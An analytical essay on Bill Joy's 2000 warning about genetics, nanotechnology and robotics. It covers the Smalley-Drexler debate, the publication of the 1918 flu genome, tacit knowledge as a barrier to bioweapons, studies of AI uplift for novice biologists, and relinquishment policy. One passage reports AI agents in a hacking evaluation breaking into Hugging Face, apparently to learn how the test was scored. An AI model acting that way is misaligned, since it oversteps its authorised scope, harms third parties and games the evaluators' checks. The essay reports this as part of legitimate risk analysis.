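Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, thought the self-replicating robots that Drexler envisaged couldn't exist. In his 2001 Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he asked how soon the world would see them and answered "never."

Smalley gave two reasons. First, when a robot arm puts an atom in place, the new bond depends on the exact positions of all the atoms nearby, so the robot would need a separate arm to control each of them. The reaction takes place in a space only about a nanometer (a billionth of a meter) across, and the robot's fingers, which are also made of atoms, are too fat to fit. Second, the fingers are too sticky, because an atom that bonds to a finger often can't be released at the right moment. These objections predate Joy's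 essay. A scientist used the same two phrases in a 1997 interview, the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*.

Drexler answered in a 2003 open letter, which the magazine Chemical & Engineering News published that December with three further letters. Baum (2003) introduced the exchange in *Nanotechnology*. Drexler said he had never proposed fingers for individual atoms. His assemblers would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbors and need no separate control. Enzymes also work without such fingers, as do ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins.

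Smalley accepted the comparison but replied that enzymes work in water, so a machine that relied on them could make wood, flesh and bone but not silicon, steel or copper. He argued that if Drexler meant something that worked like an enzyme without water, Drexler was assuming a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries.

Drexler replied that his system would contain no enzymes. In a desktop factory, computers would control conveyors and positioning devices that lined up molecules so that they met only in the right places, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley thought this was a fantasy. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and that the list of reactions that could work reliably was "very, very short." He ended by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had recently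 read thirty essays by schoolchildren in Houston, nearly half of whom assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of them were deeply worried.

Drexler was right that a reaction doesn't need a separate "finger" to manipulate each atom, since ribosomes work without them. In 1999 Hyojune Lee and Wilson Ho had also used the tip of a microscope to pick up single carbon monoxide molecules and bond them to single iron atoms. But they performed only one reaction, in a vacuum, at about minus 260 degrees Celsius. Smalley's later argument was better because he asked how many different reactions a dry, mechanical system could perform reliably, and Drexler had calculations but no working machine. The Foresight Institute emphasized that Smalley now accepted assemblers with enzyme-like tools, but gave less weight to what he thought such tools could never make.

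In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies took a middle position on molecular manufacturing. It did not call the technology impossible, but said that nobody could yet predict the range of reactions, error rates and speeds such systems might achieve, and it called for experiments. Joy's estimate in 2000, "quite likely within the next 20 years," therefore had little support, since nobody could have known the answer then either.

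Drexler's position on policy in the exchange was also far from Joy's. He thought the dangers made vigorous research by the United States and its allies essential, because failing to develop molecular manufacturing in a competitive world would amount to unilateral disarmament.

### Factories that can't escape

By 2003 Drexler was describing factories without roaming replicators. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, made the case for such factories in detail in a paper called "Safe Exponential Manufacturing." Production could still double repeatedly, because each factory could build another. But the small machines inside would be fixed in place and would depend on outside power, prepared chemicals and instructions, so one that came loose would be harmless.

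The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Freitas and Merkle quote, listed five things that gray goo would need in one tiny package:

- a way to move through the environment;
- a shell against chemicals and ultraviolet light;
- a complete set of blueprints and a computer to read them;
- a metabolism that turns random matter into usable chemicals;
- the equipment to turn those chemicals into new machines.

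A factory needs only part of this. Nobody would add the rest by mistake, and a manufacturer would have no reason to add it on purpose, because it would make the machines less efficient. The center concluded that developing molecular manufacturing posed no risk of accidental gray goo at any point. That conclusion is too strong, since the technology doesn't exist and nobody knows what designs people would try first. Still, the argument is a good answer to Joy's claim about a simple laboratory accident.

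It is a much weaker answer to deliberate misuse. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that someone could, with great difficulty, build a free-living replicator, and said the law should prohibit it. The center worried about blackmailers and about hobbyists like those who release computer viruses for fun. Freitas and Merkle pointed out that a safe version of a technology doesn't stop people from building a dangerous one. Phoenix and Drexler thought ordinary weapons were the greater threat, because they would be easier to build and governments would want them. A factory that doubles every few days could arm a country quickly without any machine leaving the building. If they were right, the main danger of nanotechnology is closer to the arms race Joy feared than to premise 3.

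The Foresight Institute's guidelines came out of a workshop in February 1999, before Joy's essay appeared. The June 2000 version required that artificial replicators be unable to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers could ensure this by making a replicator depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that doesn't occur in nature. They could also use what Merkle called a broadcast architecture, in which the machines carry no complete instructions and receive each step from a central computer, so they stop copying themselves if the broadcast stops. These are sensible precautions against accidents, but the guidelines were voluntary and could not stop a builder who chose to ignore them.

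The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to review nanotechnology in 2003, when newspapers were running many stories about gray goo and Prince Charles had called attention to the field's risks. In their July 2004 report, they judged self-replicating machines too distant to concern regulators. Munshi, Kurian and colleagues write in *A Map of the Nanoworld* that the report's warnings concerned more immediate risks, such as possible harm to people and other organisms from tiny particles in actual products. Drexler told *Nature* the same year that he wished he had never used the term "gray goo."

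### The essay and American funding

Drexler's supporters complained that the US government had used his vision to raise money for nanotechnology and then refused to fund it. Some of them blamed fear of gray goo, which Joy had done more than anyone to spread. This is partly true, but the dates don't support a strong version of the claim.

A committee of federal agencies submitted a draft plan for nanotechnology research in August 1999, according to Munshi and colleagues. President Clinton announced the resulting National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, two months before Joy's essay appeared. The program covered a wide range of work on very small structures, most of it unrelated to assemblers. Contempt for Drexler's followers also predated the essay, since the scientist in the 1997 Los Angeles Times interview had compared them to a fan club. The essay can't have caused choices that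 officials and scientists had already made.

Joy's essay could have made those choices harder to reverse, since leaders of the field now had a public relations problem. According to Baum, Smalley thought talk of dangers threatened public support. Baum gives the essay and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) as examples of how such talk had spread. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Hughes (2007) says the essay introduced many watchdog groups to the subject. One of them, ETC, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until safety questions were settled. Anyone who wanted funding for new materials or better chips had a good reason to say that assemblers were impossible.

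Drexler made this argument himself in a 2004 article, "Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding." He accused a coalition of researchers of excluding molecular manufacturing, partly because they feared that public concern would interfere with their grants. The exclusion was clearest in Congress. A bill passed by the House in 2003 required a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, but the final law instead required one of "molecular self-assembly," in which molecules arrange themselves, a process chemists were already using. But The New Atlantis reported that politicians discussing the industrial potential of nanotechnology had Drexler's version in mind and believed they were investing in it.

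No official record shows that Joy's essay changed a funding decision. Doubts about feasibility, which chemists like Smalley sincerely held, would have been enough to keep most of the money away from assemblers. At most, the evidence shows that Joy helped make an already unpopular idea less popular. If that did slow work on assemblers, he got some of the relinquishment he wanted, though the people who brought it about denied that assemblers were feasible.

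### Assemblers by 2020

Joy expected assemblers by about 2020. As of December 2026, nobody has built one, or any self-replicating nanomachine that could survive outside a laboratory. He was also wrong about where the money for the breakthrough would come from.

Chemists have nevertheless built molecular machines that do some of what Smalley doubted. J. Fraser Stoddart, who worked on the UCLA switches, shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for helping to create molecular machines. In 2013 David Leigh's group at Manchester made a rotaxane whose ring moves along a track, collects three amino acids in order and joins them into a chain. The machine needs no enzyme or ribosome, but it takes about twelve hours to add each amino acid, while a ribosome adds many every second. Once the ring reaches the end of the track, the machine cannot be used again.

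The nearest thing to a self-copying assembler is made of DNA. In 2023 Feng Zhou and colleagues described in Science Robotics a device about 100 nanometers across that grips separate pieces of DNA, folds them into position for joining, releases the product and starts again. It can build copies of itself that work in the same way, but only if researchers supply specially designed parts and drive each step by changing the temperature and shining ultraviolet light. The device has no metabolism and can't work with metals or diamond, so it is much closer to the guidelines' safe replicator than to the gray goo Joy warned about.

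These machines show that molecules can build other molecules in a programmed order and that an artificial device can reproduce its own structure. They haven't shown that a machine can do this quickly with a wide choice of materials, or gather its own raw materials. Premise 3 needs a replicator that can find its own food, and in nanotechnology such a replicator is still hypothetical. Only living cells are known to do this, and genetic engineers were already modifying them when Joy wrote.

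## Destruction through knowledge alone

Premise 4 is that knowledge alone will put mass destruction within the reach of individuals. Joy applied it to all three GNR technologies, but it is most plausible for biology, because diseases already copy themselves and biologists could already alter living things in 2000. For biology, he only had to predict that many more people would become able to do what specialists already did, without any new breakthrough.

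Joy modeled the term "knowledge-enabled mass destruction," or KMD, on "weapons of mass destruction," the usual name for nuclear, biological and chemical arms. The table shows how KMD would differ from twentieth-century weapons.

| | Nuclear weapons | Chemical and older biological weapons | KMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | Plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to get | Easier to get, but usually in large quantities | Nothing rare |
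| Facilities | Reactors or enrichment plants | Usually a large program | A small laboratory or a computer |
| Secrecy | Governments guard the designs | Governments did most of the work and kept much of it secret | Companies and universities spread the knowledge |
| Capable actors | A few states | States and perhaps large organizations | Individuals and small groups |

Joy was right to write only that chemical and biological programs "tended" to be large. In 1995 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, killed 13 people by releasing the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. But the cult was rich, had trained chemists and had built its own plant, so it was more like a small state program than a lone attacker. Sarin also differs from the weapon Joy feared, which would go on spreading after the attacker had finished.

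### From commerce to a single attacker

In this argument, companies develop GNR technologies to sell them, so the know-how spreads through products, publications and employees who change jobs, and no government can keep it inside a national laboratory. Much of the technology is also information, which anyone can copy for almost nothing. Joy wrote that ideas, unlike uranium, "don't need to be mined and refined." In an interview with Huang (2006), *How much do we need to know?*, he said that the new technologies tend to be digital and that people can download the gene sequences of pathogens from the internet. Self-replication then multiplies a small start, so if all this is right, one malicious person could carry out an attack without a factory.

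The last step depends heavily on how many people are capable of an attack. Suppose one capable person in ten million would try each year. If 1,000 people have the ability, the chance of at least one attempt in a decade is about one in a thousand. If a million people have it, the chance is about 63 percent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why Joy could be alarmed without thinking that people were getting worse. Much therefore depends on whether "knowledge alone" means what a trained biologist knows or what anyone can look up.

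Joy's title suggests extinction, but he told Huang that he didn't believe humanity would die out this century, "though we could make a pretty big mess." He said that people with access to self-replicating technologies could cause a pandemic.

### A novel, an editorial and a peptide

Joy's picture of the lone attacker comes from Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague* (1982), in which a terrorist bomb in Ireland kills the wife and children of John O'Neill, an American molecular biologist. O'Neill creates a disease that kills only women and releases it in Ireland, Britain and Libya, the countries he blames, but it spreads far beyond them.

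O'Neill already has the plan's rarest requirement, years of professional training. Joy half acknowledges this when he says people are lucky that Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. Kaczynski was highly intelligent, had a doctorate and spent seventeen years attacking strangers, yet he used only bombs. If knowledge alone had been enough in his time, he might have learned the biology from a library. Joy could fairly answer that his premise was about the coming decades.

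The nearest real case to what Joy described is the anthrax attacks of autumn 2001, when someone mailed spores to American journalists and senators. Five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the Army's biodefense laboratory, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. If the FBI was right, the attacker worked alone, as Joy feared, but he had an expert's skills and access to a government laboratory, so the case doesn't fit Joy's premise that knowledge alone would be enough.

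Joy's other main source on genetics was an editorial in the same issue of Wired by his friends Amory and Hunter Lovins, who ran an environmental research institute in Colorado. In *A Tale of Two Botanies*, Lovins and Lovins (2000) complained that companies were moving genes between species that could never interbreed, testing the results briefly and selling them worldwide. They warned that engineered plants reproduce and spread their genes, so a mistake may show up only when nobody can undo it, because "novel lifeforms aren't recallable." They also stated as fact that pollen from insect-resistant corn kills monarch butterflies, but field studies published in 2001 found the risk to monarch populations negligible.

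This is an argument about haste and accidents, and it supports premise 3 better than premise 4. Lovins and Lovins worried about identifiable companies with government permits. Joy quoted their complaint that the new botany develops plants for economic rather than evolutionary success, then left the crops aside. He thought that rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing if its makers took proper care. He described his own main concern as "narrower". He feared that genetic engineering gives people the power to create a White Plague through military work, an accident or terrorism.

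He doesn't explain why he narrowed his focus, but it was probably because his subject was human extinction. A bad crop could damage farms and wild plants over many seasons, and regulators could at least stop sales during that time. A contagious disease could kill millions of people within months. It was reasonable for him to pass over crops and concentrate on disease, though crop safety was the part of genetic engineering for which he had evidence.

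The self-copying peptide that Joy cited has even less to do with weapons. David Lee, Reza Ghadiri and colleagues at the Scripps Research Institute reported it in Nature in August 1996. In their experiment, a finished chain held two ready-made halves side by side, which made them join faster. The new chain could then do the same for other pairs. Stuart Kauffman's comment in the same issue suggested that self-reproducing molecules might not have to be anything like DNA, an important idea about how life began.

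The peptide didn't multiply the way Joy feared. Its production rate rose only with the square root of the number of finished chains, so four times as many chains made new ones only twice as fast. Growth like that produces about a hundred times as many copies in ten times the time, which is far slower than repeated doubling. The peptide also couldn't infect anything, and nature is full of far better replicators, so the experiment gave a would-be attacker no help.

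### The 1918 influenza genome

In October 2005 Joy applied his premise to a real publication. American scientists had sequenced the complete genome of the influenza virus that killed about 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and used it to rebuild the virus. They published their papers in Nature and Science, and the sequence went into GenBank, a public database. KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be 'un-published'* (2005) reported that, within days, Kurzweil asked for the sequence to be removed. On October 17 he and Joy made the case together in the New York Times.

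In *A recipe for destruction*, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called publishing the virus's genome "extremely foolish" and the genome itself "essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction." They thought it more dangerous than the design of an atomic bomb, because a bomb builder still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and one bomb in a city might kill a million people, while a contagious virus could kill tens of millions. They proposed that scientists publish particular findings, such as why the virus was so severe, and share the full sequence only with colleagues who gave security assurances. They also wanted international agreements to limit such publications and a new Manhattan Project to develop defenses against viruses.

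On October 5, in *Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus*, the officials responsible had already defended publication. They were Fauci and Gerberding (2005), who directed the government's infectious disease institute and its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A bird flu was then killing people in Asia, and they expected the work to help scientists recognize whether it was becoming able to spread between humans, and to find new drugs and vaccines. They wrote that the techniques were not new and were open to "anyone with the will and means," and that a worldwide ban on such research could not be enforced. A national biosecurity advisory board had unanimously endorsed publication.

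That review was less of a safeguard than it sounds, because the board could only give advice. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*, the secretary of health insisted on the review at the last minute. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, maintained that he could and would have published the paper whatever the board decided, because the research wasn't classified. Phillip Sharp, a Nobel laureate at MIT, wrote in the same journal that the public could take reassurance from the number of bodies involved.

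The officials' point about technique supports both sides. If other laboratories could already do such work, hiding one sequence would have achieved little, but the capability was also spreading much as Joy had said. However, "means" includes more than the sequence. The team that rebuilt the virus also had trained virologists and a high-security government laboratory, which someone who downloaded the sequence would not get with it. More than twenty years later, there is no known case of anyone using the sequence in an attack. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether would-be attackers lacked the ability or hardly any existed.

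The article also departed from the essay. In 2000, Joy had dismissed defenses against genetic engineering in two sentences, under premise 5, but he now called for a national program to build them. Withholding one kind of data while research continues is much closer to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment than to giving up a field.

### Skill that nobody can download

Kurzweil and Joy compared a genome to a bomb design, as if the rest were a matter of following instructions. Researchers who study laboratories and weapons programs think the comparison leaves out tacit knowledge, the skill that people have but can't fully put into words. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) distinguish three kinds in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*. Weak tacit knowledge is what experts could write down but don't. Somatic knowledge is physical skill that people get only by practice. Collective knowledge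 is spread across a team, so no single person has all of it.

A Soviet case shows how much hands-on experience can matter. In violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union designed an anthrax weapon at one institute and sent samples and detailed protocols to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recounts in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that the factory needed five years to produce it. The staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site then took three more years, and the result differed from the original. The factory had professional staff, state funding, a sample and full instructions, while Joy's attacker would have at most the instructions.

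Secrecy makes the work harder because people who must hide can't consult freely. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, finds the same obstacles in South Africa's program and in Aum Shinrikyo. The cult had money and scientists, but it tried and failed to kill people with biological agents before it turned to sarin.

Standard parts and cheaper equipment don't remove the problem either. Enthusiasts for synthetic biology, which aims to make living things easier to engineer, have often said it would let almost anybody engineer them. Jefferson and colleagues looked at studies of student teams in iGEM, an annual competition to build biological systems. Even with professors to guide them, the students went through many rounds of failed experiments. One who had hoped to learn laboratory work gave up after a few weeks because there wasn't time to master the basics. As a synthetic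 biologist has pointed out, engineers build planes from standard parts, but that doesn't enable a member of the public to build and fly one.

The historical cases don't settle the matter, though. Anthrax doesn't normally pass from person to person, so a military program has to produce it in bulk, and much of the trouble at Stepnogorsk was in production. Joy was thinking of diseases that spread by themselves. But smallpox is contagious, and the Soviet smallpox weapon ran into the same difficulty when it moved between sites, so self-replication doesn't remove the need for skill.

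Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), writing with colleagues at the pandemic-prevention organization SecureBio, object in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the term "tacit knowledge" covers very different skills. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to adjust a procedure to local conditions takes months to years and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has described takes years. They conclude that lack of laboratory experience is a weak safeguard, since American universities awarded about 131,500 biology degrees in 2022 alone.

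Those graduates had teachers, and very few of them could build a dangerous virus. Still, Jia and colleagues are right that the barrier is lower for some people than for others. Joy's premise looks false if it means that anyone who reads the right documents can cause a plague, but it is more plausible if it means that a growing number of people have most of the skills, which is the number that matters in the earlier calculation.

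### What AI adds

Tacit knowledge is a much weaker defense if a machine can supply it, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts. She argues that AI produces more written instructions, that a novice can't tell when they are wrong, and that even correct ones don't teach manual skill. She adds that a biological agent in a laboratory is not yet a weapon, and that most assessments of AI look only at the first stage of making one.

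In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the question directly. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks simulated building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Participants had no teacher or written procedures. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of the time, without their usual safety filters.

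AI made no measurable difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers' best estimate is that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the chance, to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

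On biology tasks done at a computer, however, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not using the models to their full ability. Together, the two studies suggest that AI had gone a long way toward supplying the knowledge in premise 4 but not the manual skill.

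A reanalysis of the laboratory trial complicates this. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and the research organization RAND read the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They concentrated on one task that required planning at a computer before any work by hand. Sixty people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials, and the original study counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. The notebooks showed that only 29 went on to use a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those (41 percent) succeeded.

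The other 31 had failed before they reached the hands-on work, often because the models gave them bad advice. If everyone had started with a good plan, fewer than 41 percent might have succeeded at the hands-on work, since the people who planned well may also have been more capable. But the trial can't support the view that manual skill was the only obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and are better at answering badly worded questions, so current models can probably help a beginner more than the trial suggests.

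It is still weak evidence about the chance of an attack. The organizers supplied the laboratory, nobody had to work in secret, and a harmless virus is several stages short of a weapon. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), Turner, who spent about fifteen years in and around biodefense, asks how far the usual tests of AI models are from an estimate of real-world risk. Governments are already issuing warnings without a better estimate. In October 2026, Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, warned that AI could "change the stakes" on biological weapons (CNA, *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*, 2026).

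### Software that copies itself

McCallum also warned of more cyberattacks. Joy had played down that danger, treating runaway copying on computer networks as a nuisance compared with the physical damage that GNR could do. That contrast held until 2010, when security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a self-copying program that had wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant by changing their speed. In 2017 another self-copying program, WannaCry, spread through British hospitals, which had to cancel thousands of appointments.

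Software is the clearest case of premise 4, because an attacker needs hardly any materials and no manual skill. AI has also done more to spread the ability to attack in software than in any other field. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* says that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks between September and late November 2026. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, or with stolen access to better ones. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*, Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of break-ins in the first sixteen days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, so the daily rate had risen about eightfold. Many of the attacks probably involved AI.

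One attack that year had no malicious person behind it, whereas Joy assumes that somebody has to want the damage. In July, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own), the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR investigated in August and found that about 700 agents had taken part, apparently mostly to learn how the test was scored.

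Knowledge has therefore enabled many more people to cause large-scale disruption, as Joy predicted, but this has happened in the field he worried about least and without mass killing. The British agency thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. A software company can also send a repair to millions of machines within a day, whereas the first Covid-19 vaccines took most of a year to reach the public, even though scientists developed them at record speed.

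## Relinquishment as a policy

Joy argued for giving up research because he thought defenses against GNR, such as vaccines and software repairs, would fail. He defines relinquishment as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge." Most policies on dangerous technology control what people make or sell, but Joy also wanted to control what they research.

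Several milder policies are easy to confuse with this one. The table applies each of them to research on dangerous viruses.

| Policy | What researchers could do | When the restriction would end |
|---|---|---|
| Relinquishment | Nobody engineers viruses or studies how to do it | Never, unless people change their minds |
| Fine-grained relinquishment | Engineer viruses for vaccines and treatments, but never make one deadlier or more contagious | Never, unless people change their minds |
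| Regulation | Do either kind of work, with a license and under safety rules | The rules stay, but the work goes on |
| Temporary pause | Nothing risky for now | On a set date, or when researchers meet a stated condition |
| Defenses first | Risky work only after governments have built vaccine factories and disease monitoring | When the defenses are ready |

Biologists had already tried a pause in July 1974, when Paul Berg and ten other American scientists asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers complied. The following February they met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with containment rules under which the work could resume. Joy doesn't discuss this episode, although it is closer to his subject than nuclear weapons are, because the scientists stopped peaceful research that looked very promising, if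 only for a few months.

Joy didn't quite say that people should give up whole fields, though his critics usually read him that way. He accepted vitamin-enriched rice, and when he discussed inspections he wrote of "certain" GNR technologies. But he didn't list the technologies he wanted people to give up, so he was easy to misread.

### The argument by elimination

Joy considered two other ways to survive, leaving Earth and building shields, and rejected both. Advocates of leaving proposed colonizing the galaxy with von Neumann probes, machines that would fly to another star and build copies of themselves there before moving on. Joy asked what would happen to those left behind. He could also have objected that this escape depends on a machine that copies itself in the wild, which is what he most wanted to prevent. He thought that on Kurzweil and Moravec's timetable, people might need to leave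 by the middle of this century. Nobody has yet built a settlement that could survive without supplies from Earth, so he was right not to count on one.

Joy's argument against shields began with missile defense. He quotes Arthur C. Clarke against a national shield. Clarke granted that a very expensive local defense might stop all but a few percent of missiles. He expected a total defense to become possible in about a century, but thought the same technology would by then have produced weapons far worse than missiles. Joy later gave Walker a more general reason, which was that attackers have the advantage because "defense has to be perfect." He said a society would have to stop every virus, including those it had never seen.

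That is nearly true of nuclear missiles. In the 1980s the Soviet Union had about 10,000 strategic warheads, so a shield that missed 3 percent would have let through 300. But in an epidemic where each infected person would normally infect three others, measures that prevent just over two-thirds of infections will make the outbreak shrink. Those measures can include clean air, masks and isolation, which don't require anyone to recognize the virus in advance. Self-replication lets an attack start small, but it also means an imperfect defense can work, because preventing one infection also prevents all the later ones it would have caused.

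This has limits. People have to act before too many are ill. A disease as contagious as measles, in which one case can infect about fifteen others, keeps spreading until people prevent more than 93 percent of infections. An organism that could live in soil or seawater wouldn't depend on human contact. Joy's other objection, that a shield might attack what it protects, is reasonable for Drexler's roaming nanomachines but not for a vaccine factory. Premise 5 is therefore much too strong as a general rule.

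Relinquishment also has to meet the standard Joy set for shields. If premise 4 is right and one person with the right knowledge can cause a catastrophe, relinquishment can fail because one person refuses to give up the work. Joy could answer only that people must stop before the knowledge exists. This explains why he wanted to limit knowledge as well as products, and why he warned that the "fail-safe point" was approaching fast. Relinquishment is therefore weakest against engineered diseases, since biologists already knew a great deal about how to alter viruses.

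Even if leaving Earth and building shields both fail, relinquishment isn't necessarily the only option left. In the essay, Joy didn't consider licenses, a pause or ordinary public health as alternatives. Brown and Duguid made the related point that a technology can move fast without being uncontrollable.

### How large the risk was

Joy cites John Leslie's 30 percent risk of extinction without giving the period it covers. In *The End of the World* (1996), Leslie gave humanity perhaps a 70 percent chance of surviving the next five centuries. If the danger were the same every year, the risk would be about 7 percent per century, or 2 percent between 2000 and 2030. Leslie didn't say the danger was constant, and he may well have thought it greater in the near future. His estimate also covered causes unrelated to GNR, such as nuclear war. Readers who saw "30 percent" in an essay about the next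 few decades would have been much more alarmed than his book justifies.

In a note, Joy adds that the risk is substantially higher for anyone who accepts the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter devised. If humanity will last for millions of years and spread through the galaxy, people alive now are among the very first humans. Carter thought people should be reluctant to believe that they are so exceptional, and should therefore raise their existing estimate of the risk of extinction. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning works. Joy called it controversial when he used it in his October 1999 talk, but the essay's note doesn't include that warning.

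Kurzweil's "better than even chance" has no stated time period either. Neither figure shows how much relinquishment would reduce the risk, which matters more for choosing a policy than the size of the risk.

### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, without waiting for any other country. Joy called this a "shining example" of relinquishment. In his account, Americans had realized that the weapons were very hard to develop but easy to copy, so their own research would eventually help hostile states and terrorists. This is a good argument, and it applies to any technology that is much harder to invent than to copy.

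But Nixon gave up little by renouncing biological weapons. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies, its military planners doubted that biological weapons were useful in battle, and no company had to withdraw a product. Companies and armies value AI and genetic engineering far more than the Army valued biological weapons.

Nixon also gave up biological weapons without giving up the knowledge behind them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing and stockpiling biological agents that have no peaceful or protective justification, but it does not ban biological research in general. The Army kept a biodefense laboratory, where the anthrax mailer of 2001 worked, according to the FBI. Joy's main precedent is therefore an example of fine-grained relinquishment, which Kurzweil proposed as an alternative to Joy's policy.

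The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it. From about 1973 it ran a secret weapons program through an ostensibly civilian organization called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people and prepared smallpox, plague and anthrax as weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed. Joy doesn't mention any of this, though it had been public for eight years when he wrote.

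The Soviet program shows that a large country can hide forbidden research for almost twenty years when nobody has the right to look. It doesn't prove that a ban can't be enforced, because the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. It also doesn't show that Nixon was wrong to give up germ weapons, since the United States was probably no less safe without them. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet program from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who directed one of its institutes and defected to Britain in 1989. His disclosure supports Joy's belief in whistleblowers more than his belief in treaties.

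The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which Joy also cites, is a better model because it set up an inspectorate. By July 2023 its inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile member states had declared. But Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013, so inspections have not stopped all cheating.

Joy hoped these treaties would start a "habit of relinquishing dangerous technologies" and that nuclear weapons would be next. He thought cutting them to 100 worldwide would remove the threat of extinction. About 12,000 still exist.

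### Enforcement

Joy knew his proposal would be hard to enforce. He wrote that verification gets harder as forbidden work becomes more difficult to distinguish from legitimate work. Inspectors would have to examine companies' computers as well as their buildings, so companies would need new protection for trade secrets. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom.

He also wanted scientists to take an oath and to report colleagues who broke it, even "at high personal cost." He saw this as answering a call from Hans Bethe, a senior physicist from the Manhattan Project, for all scientists to stop work on weapons of mass destruction. The legal scholar John McGinnis objected in "Accelerating AI" (2010) that scientists may face pressure from their governments, want the profits, or simply disagree with Joy. They may also not know which discoveries will prove harmful. An oath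 could still help when a researcher can see the danger, as Pasechnik could. A practical obstacle is that whistleblowers lose their jobs. Regan (2000), in *'Do no harm,' scientists are told*, described a fund for institutes that would employ such "refugee" scientists, and reported that four or five of them already existed in continental Europe.

In August 2000 Joy published a more definite program in the French newspaper Libération. Joy (2000), in *Gare aux robots cinglés* ("Beware of crazy robots"), proposed five measures:

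- an oath for scientists and engineers;
- a public debate to assess the risks of new technologies;
- compulsory insurance, at a high price, for companies that use dangerous techniques;
- secure laboratories under international control for extremely dangerous work, such as research on the smallpox genome, even when the work is commercial;
- an outright ban on a few technologies, such as unrestricted nanotechnology.

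Only the last of these is relinquishment, and it is narrow. Joy noted that some leading nanotechnologists already agreed with it. He had asked for an oath and a wide public discussion in the essay, but the insurance and the secure laboratories were new. Both would let dangerous work continue under rules, although in the essay he had called relinquishment the only realistic course. Dixon wrote that October that Joy offered little practical help beyond relinquishment, which was fair to the essay but not to the Libération article.

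The insurance proposal conflicts with a note in the essay. The note cites David Forrest, who had written about the regulation of nanotechnology and argued that no developer could bear the cost of destroying the biosphere, so legal liability can't set the right price for that risk. Insurance has the same problem, because an insurer can't pay out more than it owns, and after an extinction nobody would be left to claim. It would work better for disasters that courts and insurers survive. A premium can also act as a ban, as Joy recognized when he said in the interview with Huang that the most expensive activities "would be withdrawn." But then someone has to estimate the risk of an event that has never happened, which is the same difficulty a regulator would face.

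Joy again discussed controlling knowledge in an interview with the New York Times Magazine. Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy in NYT* quotes him suggesting that science guilds should have authority to limit access to dangerous ideas, and that "perhaps there would be secrets." Guilds might judge the science better than officials would, but their members would be deciding about their own colleagues and competitors.

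### Cures, surveillance and secret laboratories

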